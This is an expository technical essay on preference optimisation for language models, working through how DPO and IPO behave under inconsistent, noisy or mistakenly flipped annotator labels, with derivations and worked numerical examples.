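# Does preference optimisation against a fixed reference model recover the intended objective when annotators are inconsistent?

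## The question and the terms it needs

Preference optimisation methods tune a language model on comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to make responses like the marked ones more probable, while a penalty keeps the model near a fixed starting point. Most of this work is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still follows the standard account, in which developers fine-tune a model on example answers, collect preference data, train a reward model to score responses, and tune the language model to score higher.

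Comparisons are useful where no answer key exists. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct, but a reader can say which is better without being able to write a better one. Without an answer key, though, nobody can look up which label was right when an annotator marks one poem today and the other tomorrow, clicks the wrong button, or applies a standard that a colleague rejects. The question is what the tuned model learns from such labels, and how closely that matches what the annotator or the developer wanted.

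Some developers now rely more on rewards based on what a program can check, such as whether a proof or code works. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider whether this shift makes the question obsolete in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They leave the long-run answer open, but note that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### One annotated pair

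*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair of responses. For the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", one response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. The annotators disagreed, and the paper uses the pair to illustrate disagreement over length.

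Suppose that one of these annotators, on reflection, wants a short answer to a small question. Her *intended reward*, written r*, is the score that would rank responses as she would on reflection, and it ranks the 53-word response highest. Even this reward may differ from what the developer wants. A jeweller building a shopping assistant, for example, might well prefer the list of factors.

She then has to judge the two texts. It is late, and she mistakes the tidy numbered list in the long response for effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, culture, the wording of the instructions and the design of the interface among the factors that affect human judgements. Her judgement can therefore differ from what she would want with more time.

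The judgement becomes a *recorded label*, the dataset entry that shows which response won. She may click the wrong button, or the interface may not let her record a tie. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface that offered eight grades of preference and no neutral option. Even a careful answer loses detail, since almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. When several people have labelled a pair, developers commonly keep the majority vote, so a three-to-one split and a unanimous verdict can produce the same label.

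Finally, the tuning makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. It also changes the responses to other prompts, because the same parameters produce them all. From this pair the model might learn to answer briefly, or to say "it depends" in reply to every question about gifts, and one label isn't enough to determine which. Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour largely unaudited, since the companies that do this at scale usually publish neither their data nor their labelling instructions.

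### The objective

Imagine that someone could simply hand the developer r*. A *policy*, written π, is a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The *reference policy*, written π_ref, is the fixed model from which tuning starts. The developer would then look for the policy that maximises

E[ r*(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x comes from the collection of prompts and y from the policy π. In words, this is the expected intended reward minus β times the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the responses that π itself produces, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that were rare under π_ref. The number β sets the price of that movement, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to where it began.

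Preference optimisation penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. It would answer the necklace question with the same 53 words every time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a learned reward is accurate only for responses resembling those it was trained on, and that the penalty also keeps the policy close to such responses.

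Neither reason makes π_ref evidence of what the annotator wanted. The penalty limits how far any label can move the model, whether the label is correct or mistaken. π_ref is usually the supervised fine-tuned model that wrote the responses in the pairs. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fit a substitute to the chosen responses.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r*(x, y) / β )

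Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two features of the formula matter when labels are inconsistent. First, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Second, the formula uses the reward only after dividing it by β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

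### From choices to a policy

Nobody can hand over r*. The developer has labels, and needs an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which takes the log-odds of preferring one response to another (the logarithm of the probability of that choice divided by the probability of the opposite choice) to equal the difference of their rewards:

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ) )

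Suppose the short necklace answer has a reward 1 higher than the long one. The probability of choosing it is then 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the rewards were equal, the probability would be 50%, and if the difference were 3, it would be about 95%. So an annotator who fits the model perfectly still contradicts herself. If she saw the necklace pair a hundred times, she would pick the long answer about 27 times without making a mistake in any ordinary sense. The developer can estimate the size of her preference only because her choices vary. If she always picked the same answer, the developer would learn which one she prefers but not by how much.

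*DPO* (direct preference optimisation), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, tunes a policy on preference labels in one step, without a separate reward model. It takes the reference policy, a value of β, and a list of triples, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Every candidate policy has an *implied reward*, β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is high for responses that the candidate makes more probable than the reference policy does. DPO searches for the policy whose implied reward makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. A short algebraic derivation connects this search to the objective above.

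The triples do not include who the annotator was, what day it was, which criterion she had in mind or how sure she felt. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data.

Rafailov and colleagues use r* for the latent reward that they assume generates the annotators' choices. The notation makes it easy to confuse this reward with the intended one. The two can differ when an annotator is inconsistent, and in that case recovering r* does not recover the intended reward.

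### What "not reproducible" can mean

*Test-retest agreement* measures how often the same annotator gives the same answer when she sees the same pair again. Low agreement can have several causes, which require different treatment.

Preference optimisation allows for only one kind of annotator inconsistency, the chance variation that comes from a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who picks response A over response B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference that can be quantified, and they accept that training on it can be defensible. In the Bradley-Terry model, her log-odds of picking A are log 3, which is a reward difference of about 1.1.

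A slip, by contrast, is a recorded label that reverses the annotator's preference. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases where the same person had rated identical text more than once. One person gave a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. They take the 1 as a correct verdict and the 47 as a sign of careless reading. These are ratings of single responses on a 100-point scale, so they illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how often it happens with pairs. The *flip rate*, ε, is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the one the annotator's preference would have produced. With a constant flip rate, slips affect strong preferences as often as weak ones, whereas chance variation under the Bradley-Terry model almost never overturns a strong preference.

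The criterion annotators apply may also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people revise their standards as they look at more model outputs. A PRISM annotator gave the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scores of 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can come across as balanced or evasive, depending on what stands out at the time. It is harder to establish whether the standard has really changed, and *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how much apparent drift is only a reaction to the particular outputs shown.

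On a single pair, a shifting criterion and a weak preference can look identical. An annotator who favours short answers on three days out of four picks the shorter answer 75% of the time, and so does one who chooses at random with a 75% chance of picking it. If the dataset records dates, the difference shows up across pairs, because the first annotator favours longer answers throughout the fourth day.

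Annotators also disagree with one another, even when each is consistent. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements they studied to factors such as length, format and vague prompts, and fewer to annotator error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement from people's beliefs and experience as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, similarly separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can in principle learn.

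Annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and Ghafouri and colleagues stress that retesting either person cannot reveal this difference. The difference also leaves r* undefined until the developer decides whose reward counts, or how to combine several.

Other labels reflect no preference at all. A PRISM annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues connect such cases to Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time. If an annotator with no preference picks either response with equal probability, the labels average out to no difference in reward, which does little harm. But if something else determines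 the choice, such as which response appeared on the left, the data contain a regular pattern that doesn't reflect what anyone wanted.

An error that all annotators make the same way every time produces no inconsistency. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used regression to test how people's ratings of specific faults in a response affected their overall scores for it. Refusals to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistencies in the responses had much smaller effects. An annotator who reliably overlooks a false claim in a fluent answer has excellent test-retest agreement, but her labels are wrong, and collecting more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

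### Four standards of recovery

"Recovering the intended objective" can mean at least four things. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with intended rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 1. The table lists the responses in that order, with rounded figures.

| Policy | Probabilities | Implied reward, relative to the worst response | Expected intended reward |
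|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Exact recovery | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.58 |
| Rescaled recovery | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.32 |
| Ordinal recovery only | 0.77, 0.13, 0.10 | 2, 0.2, 0 | 1.66 |
| Improving recovery only | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.7, −1.1, 0 | 1.30 |

*Exact recovery* means that the tuned policy is the intended optimum, the one the formula gives for r* at the chosen β.

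*Rescaled recovery* means that the tuned policy is the optimum of the intended objective at a different β. In the example, every reward difference has shrunk by half, which has the same effect as setting β = 2. The developer can correct this by halving β if she knows how much the differences shrank.

*Ordinal recovery* means that the implied reward ranks the responses correctly. Here the middle response has dropped almost to the level of the worst one, and no β would produce these probabilities from the intended rewards. The policy still gets more intended reward than the exact optimum (1.66 against 1.58), but only by moving further from the reference policy than the extra reward justifies under the objective. A higher reward therefore does not prove a closer match.

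*Improving recovery* means only that the tuned policy earns more intended reward than the reference policy. The policy in the last row meets this criterion even though it ranks the worst response above the middle one.

When the responses differ in intended reward, each standard implies the next weaker one. An exact policy is also a rescaled one, with a factor of 1. Rescaling by a positive factor keeps the order. A policy that ranks responses correctly has shifted probability towards the better ones, so it must beat the reference policy on average. The reverse implications do not hold. For the same labels, the answer can therefore be yes under one standard and no under another. Published theorems often address only one standard. For instance, the central result of Siththaranjan and colleagues establishes the order in which a learned reward places responses, but not the sizes of the gaps between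 them.

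## Theory: annotators whose choices vary as the method assumes

Suppose an annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the model's rewards are the ones she intends. Her choices are then inconsistent only through the chance variation that comes with weak preferences.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the usual objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a single prompt x, maximising it amounts to minimising

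E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y) / β ]

where y comes from π. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible response y, and define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

These values are positive and add up to 1, so π_r is a policy. In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimise is KL( π ‖ π_r ) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π_r are identical. The optimum is therefore π_r, which is the exact solution from the previous section with its normaliser Z(x) written out.

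Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any reward thus equals the implied reward of its own optimal policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. With σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) for the logistic function, and π* for the policy that is optimal for the annotator's rewards,

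P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

This equation connects the annotator's choices directly to the policy the developer is looking for. DPO puts a candidate policy π in the place of π* and fits it to the recorded labels. If y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

−E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

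During training, each label raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The label's weight is one minus the probability that the candidate's implied rewards give to the recorded choice. For example, the weight is 0.05 if that probability is 95%, and 0.95 if it is 5%.

### Why her contradictions do no harm

In the necklace question, suppose the annotator has labelled the pair very many times and chosen the short answer in 75% of cases. Let q be the probability of that choice according to the candidate's implied rewards. Three quarters of the labels push the short answer up, each with weight 1 − q, and one quarter push it down, each with weight q. The pushes balance when 0.75 · (1 − q) = 0.25 · q, which gives q = 0.75, and at that point the labels for the other answer stop the policy from moving any further.

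With unlimited labels, the loss for a pair is lowest when the gap in implied reward equals the log-odds of the annotator's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those log-odds are the difference in r*. If the gaps are right for every pair, the implied reward can differ from r* only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change the optimum. The tuned policy is then exactly the intended optimum, and the annotator's inconsistency only increases the number of labels needed to reach it.

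The result requires a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, a condition that a later section takes up. It also requires π_ref to give every response some probability, because the penalty becomes infinite for a policy that produces anything π_ref rules out. Finally, the comparisons must link all the responses, either directly or through a chain such as A with B and B with C. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses in which the third is never compared with the others. The labels then fix the ratio between the first two but leave the third free to take any share of the probability, so infinitely many policies fit equally well. The paper shows this for IPO, a method described below, but DPO has the same problem because its loss also contains only ratios within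 pairs.

### Noise as the unit of reward

Since only the variation in an annotator's choices shows how strong her preference is, the amount of noise in them affects the rewards that DPO learns. One way to picture the Bradley-Terry model is to suppose that every time she looks at a response, she gets an impression equal to its intended reward plus a random disturbance, and that she picks the response with the better impression. If the difference between the two disturbances follows a logistic distribution of scale s, then

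P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = σ( ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ) / s )

The model stated earlier sets s to 1. But the labels depend only on the reward gap divided by s, so a large gap with a lot of noise produces the same choices as a small gap with little noise. DPO therefore learns rewards measured in units of the annotator's noise.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and the shorter one is better by 1.10. An annotator with s = 1 picks the shorter answer 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy squares those odds to 9 to 1 and gives the shorter answer 90% of the time. A second annotator values both answers the same as the first but is twice as noisy (s = 2). He picks the shorter answer 63% of the time, and the policy tuned on his labels gives it 75% of the time. More labels from him won't help, since they only make the estimate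 of that 63% more precise.

If his noise is the same on every prompt, this is rescaled recovery, and halving β to 0.25 would restore the 90% policy, but the developer would have to know how noisy he is. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, where they say they did not meaningfully tune it. We can't tell from either value how much intended reward the developer is willing to trade for closeness to the reference policy unless we also know the annotators' noise.

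The problem is worse when annotators are more consistent on some prompts than on others. Suppose two responses to one prompt differ only by a spelling mistake, while two responses to another prompt both explain a tax rule, but one is misleading. Everyone sees the spelling mistake, though it matters little. The misleading explanation matters three times as much but is hard to spot. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the figures might be as follows.

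| Prompt | Intended reward gap | Noise (s) | Annotators pick the better response | Tuned policy produces it | Intended optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1 | 0.25 | 98% | 99.97% | 88% |
| Tax rule | 3 | 3 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

The tuned policy is most reliable on the prompts where the choice of response matters least. It ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, so ordinal recovery still holds. But the developer can't correct both rows with a single β, because the first needs a larger value and the second a smaller one.

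The smaller movement on the tax prompt can be defended as caution when there are few labels. With unlimited labels, the developer knows for certain which explanation the annotators favour, yet the policy still gives the misleading one 12% of the time because each single judgement was difficult. Asking annotators to repeat the same pairs doesn't separate stakes from noise, since test-retest agreement depends on the same quotient. The developer needs other information, such as a rating of how much the difference matters.

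### An annotator who never wavers

The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how much an annotator's choices vary, so it can't measure the gap when they never vary. Azar and colleagues consider an annotator who always prefers y to y′. The model can produce a probability of 100% only if the reward gap is infinite, and dividing the gap by the penalty weight β leaves it infinite. The optimal policy therefore never produces y′, however large β is. In terms of the pushes described above, every label pushes the policy the same way, and although each push weakens as the policy moves, no opposing push ever balances it.

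Near-certain preferences already cause some of this, because a small change in probability near 100% is a large change in log-odds. Raising the preference probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, and DPO rewards both increases equally.

A dataset can easily make an ordinary annotator look perfectly consistent, though such annotators may be rare. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80%. Three independent labels for such a pair all agree about 52% of the time. With only one label, the recorded preference is always unanimous, so the best-fitting policy for that pair alone prefers the labelled winner with certainty. In a fifth of cases, that winner is the wrong response. Reducing several labels to one by majority vote also makes the recorded preference unanimous.

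Azar and colleagues illustrate this with a small experiment. A policy over three responses starts out uniform, and the dataset contains each pair once, with one response beating both others. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds at several penalty weights. DPO converged to the winning response every time, regardless of the weight. It also gave zero probability to a response that never won a comparison. They expect the second outcome to be far more common in real data, where the space of responses is huge and many responses appear once and lose.

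These results concern the exact minimum of the loss, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with a perfectly consistent annotator. They tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write positive continuations of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier that always chose the more positive text in each pair. DPO earned more reward at every distance from the reference policy than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Noiseless labels therefore did not ruin the policy in this test. The result demonstrates improving recovery, but it does not show that β held the policy at the distance the objective calls for.

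Training a separate reward model does not remove the problem in principle. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-step method have the same optimum whenever a best-fitting finite reward exists, whether or not the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. They argue that the two-step method is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from fitting infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it lacks this protection, though stopping training early can provide some of it.

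### IPO and bounded targets

Azar and colleagues' own remedy is to stop converting preference probabilities into log-odds. *IPO* (identity preference optimisation) looks for the policy that maximises

E[ P( y preferred to y′ ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where y comes from the policy π and y′ from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes μ to be the reference policy, so that a response's reward is its chance of beating a draw from the model the developer started with. The probability that a response is preferred to a random draw from μ is its *Borda count*, a term from voting theory. Writing B(x, y) for it, the optimum has the familiar form:

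π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( B(x, y) / β )

A Borda count cannot exceed 1, so the penalty is always weighed against a finite quantity. The objective also does not assume that a reward underlies the choices, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, therefore describes IPO as free of a preference model.

Like DPO, IPO needs only the labelled pairs. Its loss is

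E[ ( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )² ]

Each label sets a target gain of exactly 1/(2β) in log-probability for the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The loss penalises overshooting and falling short equally. Contradictory labels set opposite targets, and the squared error is smallest at their average. For two equally sampled responses and a preference probability p, the resulting gap is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares the two methods for the short necklace answer, again with a uniform reference policy.

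| Annotator picks the short answer | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 75% | 90% | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 52% |

The reason for using IPO, shown in the last row, is that a larger β keeps the policy near the reference even when the annotator always chooses the same response from a pair.

The drawback is that IPO pursues a different goal. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes it as optimising preference probabilities directly rather than through a proxy reward. However, a response can win often without being much better. Suppose the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and three responses have intended rewards of 6, 1 and 0, so the first gap is five times the second. If the dataset samples all three equally, their Borda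 counts are about 0.83, 0.41 and 0.26, and the ratio between the gaps shrinks to 2.7 to one. No choice of β restores the original ratio. In this case DPO would recover the intended optimum exactly, while IPO recovers only the order.

IPO's gaps also depend on which other responses the dataset contains. Two good responses might differ by 1 in reward. If nine tenths of the sampled responses are so poor that either good one nearly always beats them, the Borda counts of the two good responses differ by about 0.02, because both win almost all their comparisons. If the dataset contains only the two good ones, the difference is 0.23. DPO with unlimited labels would find a gap of 1 in both datasets. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, shifting the sample towards better responses makes the IPO policy more concentrated,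 even for Bradley-Terry preferences.

On the spelling and tax prompts, IPO reduces the distortion but does not remove it. At β = 0.5, the policy produces the correctly spelled response 72% of the time and the sound tax explanation 61% of the time, so annotators' consistency still affects the policy more than the stakes do.

Because IPO's target is a fixed improvement on the reference policy, a chosen response that starts out much less probable than the rejected one can remain less probable after training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens even at zero IPO loss when the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability more than 1/(2β) above that of the chosen one. At β = 0.5, if the rejected response starts out ten times as probable as the chosen one, it ends up 3.7 times as probable. The implied reward ranks the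 two responses correctly even though the policy's probabilities do not. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two responses in a pair but not how far each one moves from the reference policy. Both could become much less probable while a response outside the dataset becomes more probable.

### When the noise has another shape

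The logistic curve is a convenient assumption, and there is no particular reason for an annotator's disturbances to follow it. Thurstone's model, which is older than Bradley and Terry's, uses a normal distribution instead. It still assumes one reward scale and no slips, and differs only in the curve that turns a reward gap into a probability.

DPO then misestimates the sizes of her preferences. Suppose her noise is normal and a gap of one unit produces a 75% preference. A gap of four units then produces a preference of about 99.65%, which DPO's logistic curve converts to a gap of 5.1 units for a prompt with two responses. DPO overestimates the large gap because normal noise overturns such gaps less often than logistic noise would. Noise with more frequent extremes than the logistic distribution would make DPO underestimate large gaps. Because the error grows with the gap, no single β corrects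 it, and both exact and rescaled recovery fail.

Chen and colleagues prove that IPO ranks responses correctly, regardless of which responses the dataset samples more often, if preferences are *strongly transitive*. This means that when annotators usually choose A over B and B over C, they choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both have this property. They also show that the guarantee fails if preferences are merely transitive, meaning that annotators usually choose A over C in such cases, but by any margin.

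DPO ranks responses correctly here too. With unlimited labels, its fitted rewards must reproduce each response's overall win rate against the responses in the dataset. A response with a higher intended reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, so it has a higher win rate and receives a higher fitted reward.

This argument also casts doubt on one of Azar and colleagues' examples, which has four responses. The first three form a cycle, in which each beats one of the others and loses to the other, and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that IPO favours the fourth response and DPO favours the first, which they attribute to the first beating the second 99% of the time. But the fourth has the highest overall win rate, 69% against 50% for the first, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. If every pair occurs equally often, the exact DPO optimum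 must also favour the fourth. Unequal numbers of comparisons or unfinished training could explain the difference they saw.

### Matching the annotators' frequencies

So far, the annotator's choice frequencies have served only as evidence of what would satisfy her. A rival aim is to reproduce the frequencies themselves, so that if 75% of choices favour the short answer, the model gives it 75% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this *preference matching* in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They define it as making π(y|x) proportional to exp( r(x, y) ), where r is the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always names the favourite would not show the split.

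Ordinary tuning matches the frequencies only when β = 1 and the reference policy gives all responses the same probability. A smaller β exaggerates the majority preference, as in the 90% policy above. An uneven reference policy distorts the result even at β = 1, because the tuned policy's odds equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by the annotators'. Suppose annotators favour the short necklace answer three to one, but the reference policy produces the long one nine times as often. The tuned model's odds of giving the short answer are then one to three, so it gives that answer 25% of the time. If the reference policy had produced the long answer 999 times as often, the short one would appear in only 0.3% of replies. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same general family does not prevent it,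 because the reference policy stays in the formula.

The lopsided case appears to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect the cause is length. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, and two responses that express the same views can have vastly different probabilities if their lengths differ.

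None of this requires an inconsistent annotator. The effect remains when the reward is perfect, and under the usual objective, with its KL penalty, it is not an error at all. Someone who wants matching has to change the objective. Xiao and colleagues prove that the right one, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, is

E[ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ]

which replaces closeness to the reference policy with a bonus for variety. They derive a corresponding bonus for choice models that use a function other than the exponential.

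This produced gibberish when applied directly. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and without a reference policy nothing in the objective steers the model away from them. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's output, which is low for fluent text, reached 2,344, against about 7 after ordinary tuning. Xiao and colleagues therefore restored the reference policy as a filter. Responses that it considers probable enough get the variety bonus, and the others get the usual penalty. In theory, the frequencies then match among the responses that pass the filter.

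In experiments with this version, the divergence between the tuned model's choices within pairs and the reward model's preferences fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. These figures come from different values of β. At β = 1, the best reduction for OPT-1.3B was 24%, and the Llama model's responses more than doubled in average length, from 108 to 254, and became less varied by the paper's measure. Because divergence was always measured against the learned reward model, the experiments do not establish a closer match to people.

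Matching texts is also a problem when the aim is to match opinions. If one view has a thousand natural phrasings and another has ten, and annotators like all the phrasings equally, a policy that satisfies the definition expresses the first view about 99% of the time.

Whether a model should match the annotators' choice frequencies depends on what those frequencies represent. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues likewise ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. If a single annotator wavers, matching copies her noise into the model. A model trained on her noisier colleague's choices would give the worse necklace answer 37% of the time only because he finds the comparison difficult. Matching makes more sense when the 75% consists of three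 people in four who always want the short answer. Azar and colleagues define a preference probability this way, as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response. The Bradley-Terry calculation is the same in both cases, so the developer has to find out from another source whether her 75% reflects one annotator's wavering or disagreement between people.

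## Theory: labels flipped by mistake

Suppose the annotator's choices still follow the Bradley-Terry model for her intended reward, but she sometimes clicks the wrong button, so the dataset records the opposite of her choice with probability ε, the flip rate. Assume for now that ε is the same for every pair and that slips are independent of one another.

If she would choose a response with probability p, a label in its favour can come about in two ways. Either she chooses it and does not slip, with probability (1 − ε)p, or she chooses the other one and slips, with probability ε(1 − p). The recorded preference is the sum:

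p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.2, a preference of 90% becomes 74% in the data, and one of 60% becomes 56%. The formula multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here. As long as ε is below 0.5, most labels still favour the response she prefers. At 0.5, every recorded preference is 50%, so the labels contain no information about which response she prefers.

### Strong preferences shrink most under DPO

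With unlimited labels, DPO sets the gap in implied reward equal to the log-odds of the recorded preference. The table gives the effect at ε = 0.2.

| True preference | Recorded preference | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

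Mistaken flips move all the probabilities towards 50% in the same proportion, but they don't shrink the log-odds proportionally, because the log-odds can never exceed log( (1 − ε)/ε ), or 1.39 in this case, however strong the preference. The noisier annotator in the previous section was easier to correct for, because doubling his noise halved all his gaps.

Lowering β therefore can't undo the flips. Take a uniform reference policy and β = 1, so that the intended optimum gives each preferred response its true preference probability. Lowering β to 0.476 restores a 90% preference to its true value, but it turns a 60% preference into 62% and a 99% preference into 94%, so one is now too strong and the other still too weak. Training thus fails to recover the intended objective, either exactly or up to rescaling. The order of the responses is still preserved for prompts with two responses, and the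 next section covers prompts with more.

The upper limit on the log-odds prevents DPO from driving the reward gap towards infinity when an annotator is certain which response is better. If she mislabels one time in five, the gap settles at 1.39. However, it settles at this value for every pair she is certain about, whether the worse response contains a spelling mistake or dangerous advice.

### When the reference policy favours the worse response

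A preference shrunk by flipped labels may also be too small to outweigh a reference policy that favours the worse response. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 80% and response B 20%, annotators prefer B 90% of the time, and β = 1.

With clean labels, the odds of B rise ninefold, from 0.25 to 2.25, which gives B a probability of 69%. With ε = 0.2, 74% of the recorded labels favour B, so the odds rise only by a factor of 2.85, to 0.71, and B's probability is 42%. The model still produces A more often, even though the flips did not change which response most labels favour.

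More labels would not help, because these figures already assume an unlimited number. In this example, A stays ahead at any flip rate above 12.5%. Even if every annotator preferred B with complete certainty, a 20% flip rate would leave B only level with A, because the recorded odds of 4 to 1 for B would cancel the reference policy's odds of 4 to 1 for A.

The training still worked by the weaker standards, because the implied reward ranks B above A and B's share has doubled. But a user who sees only the model's most probable reply would notice no improvement.

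### IPO only needs a different β

Flips have a simpler effect on IPO. A response's Borda count is an average of preference probabilities, so they turn B(x, y) into ε + (1 − 2ε)B(x, y). Putting this into IPO's optimum gives

π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( ( ε + (1 − 2ε)B(x, y) ) / β )

The term ε/β is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. What remains is

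π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( B(x, y) / β′ ), where β′ = β / (1 − 2ε)

Training IPO on flipped labels therefore gives exactly the policy that clean labels would have given at a larger β. With ε = 0.2, a β of 0.5 has the same effect as a β of 0.83 with clean labels. If an annotator prefers the short necklace answer 75% of the time and the reference policy is uniform, the flips reduce the tuned policy's probability of giving that answer from 62% to 57%. A developer who knows the flip rate can restore the 62% by multiplying β by 0.6.

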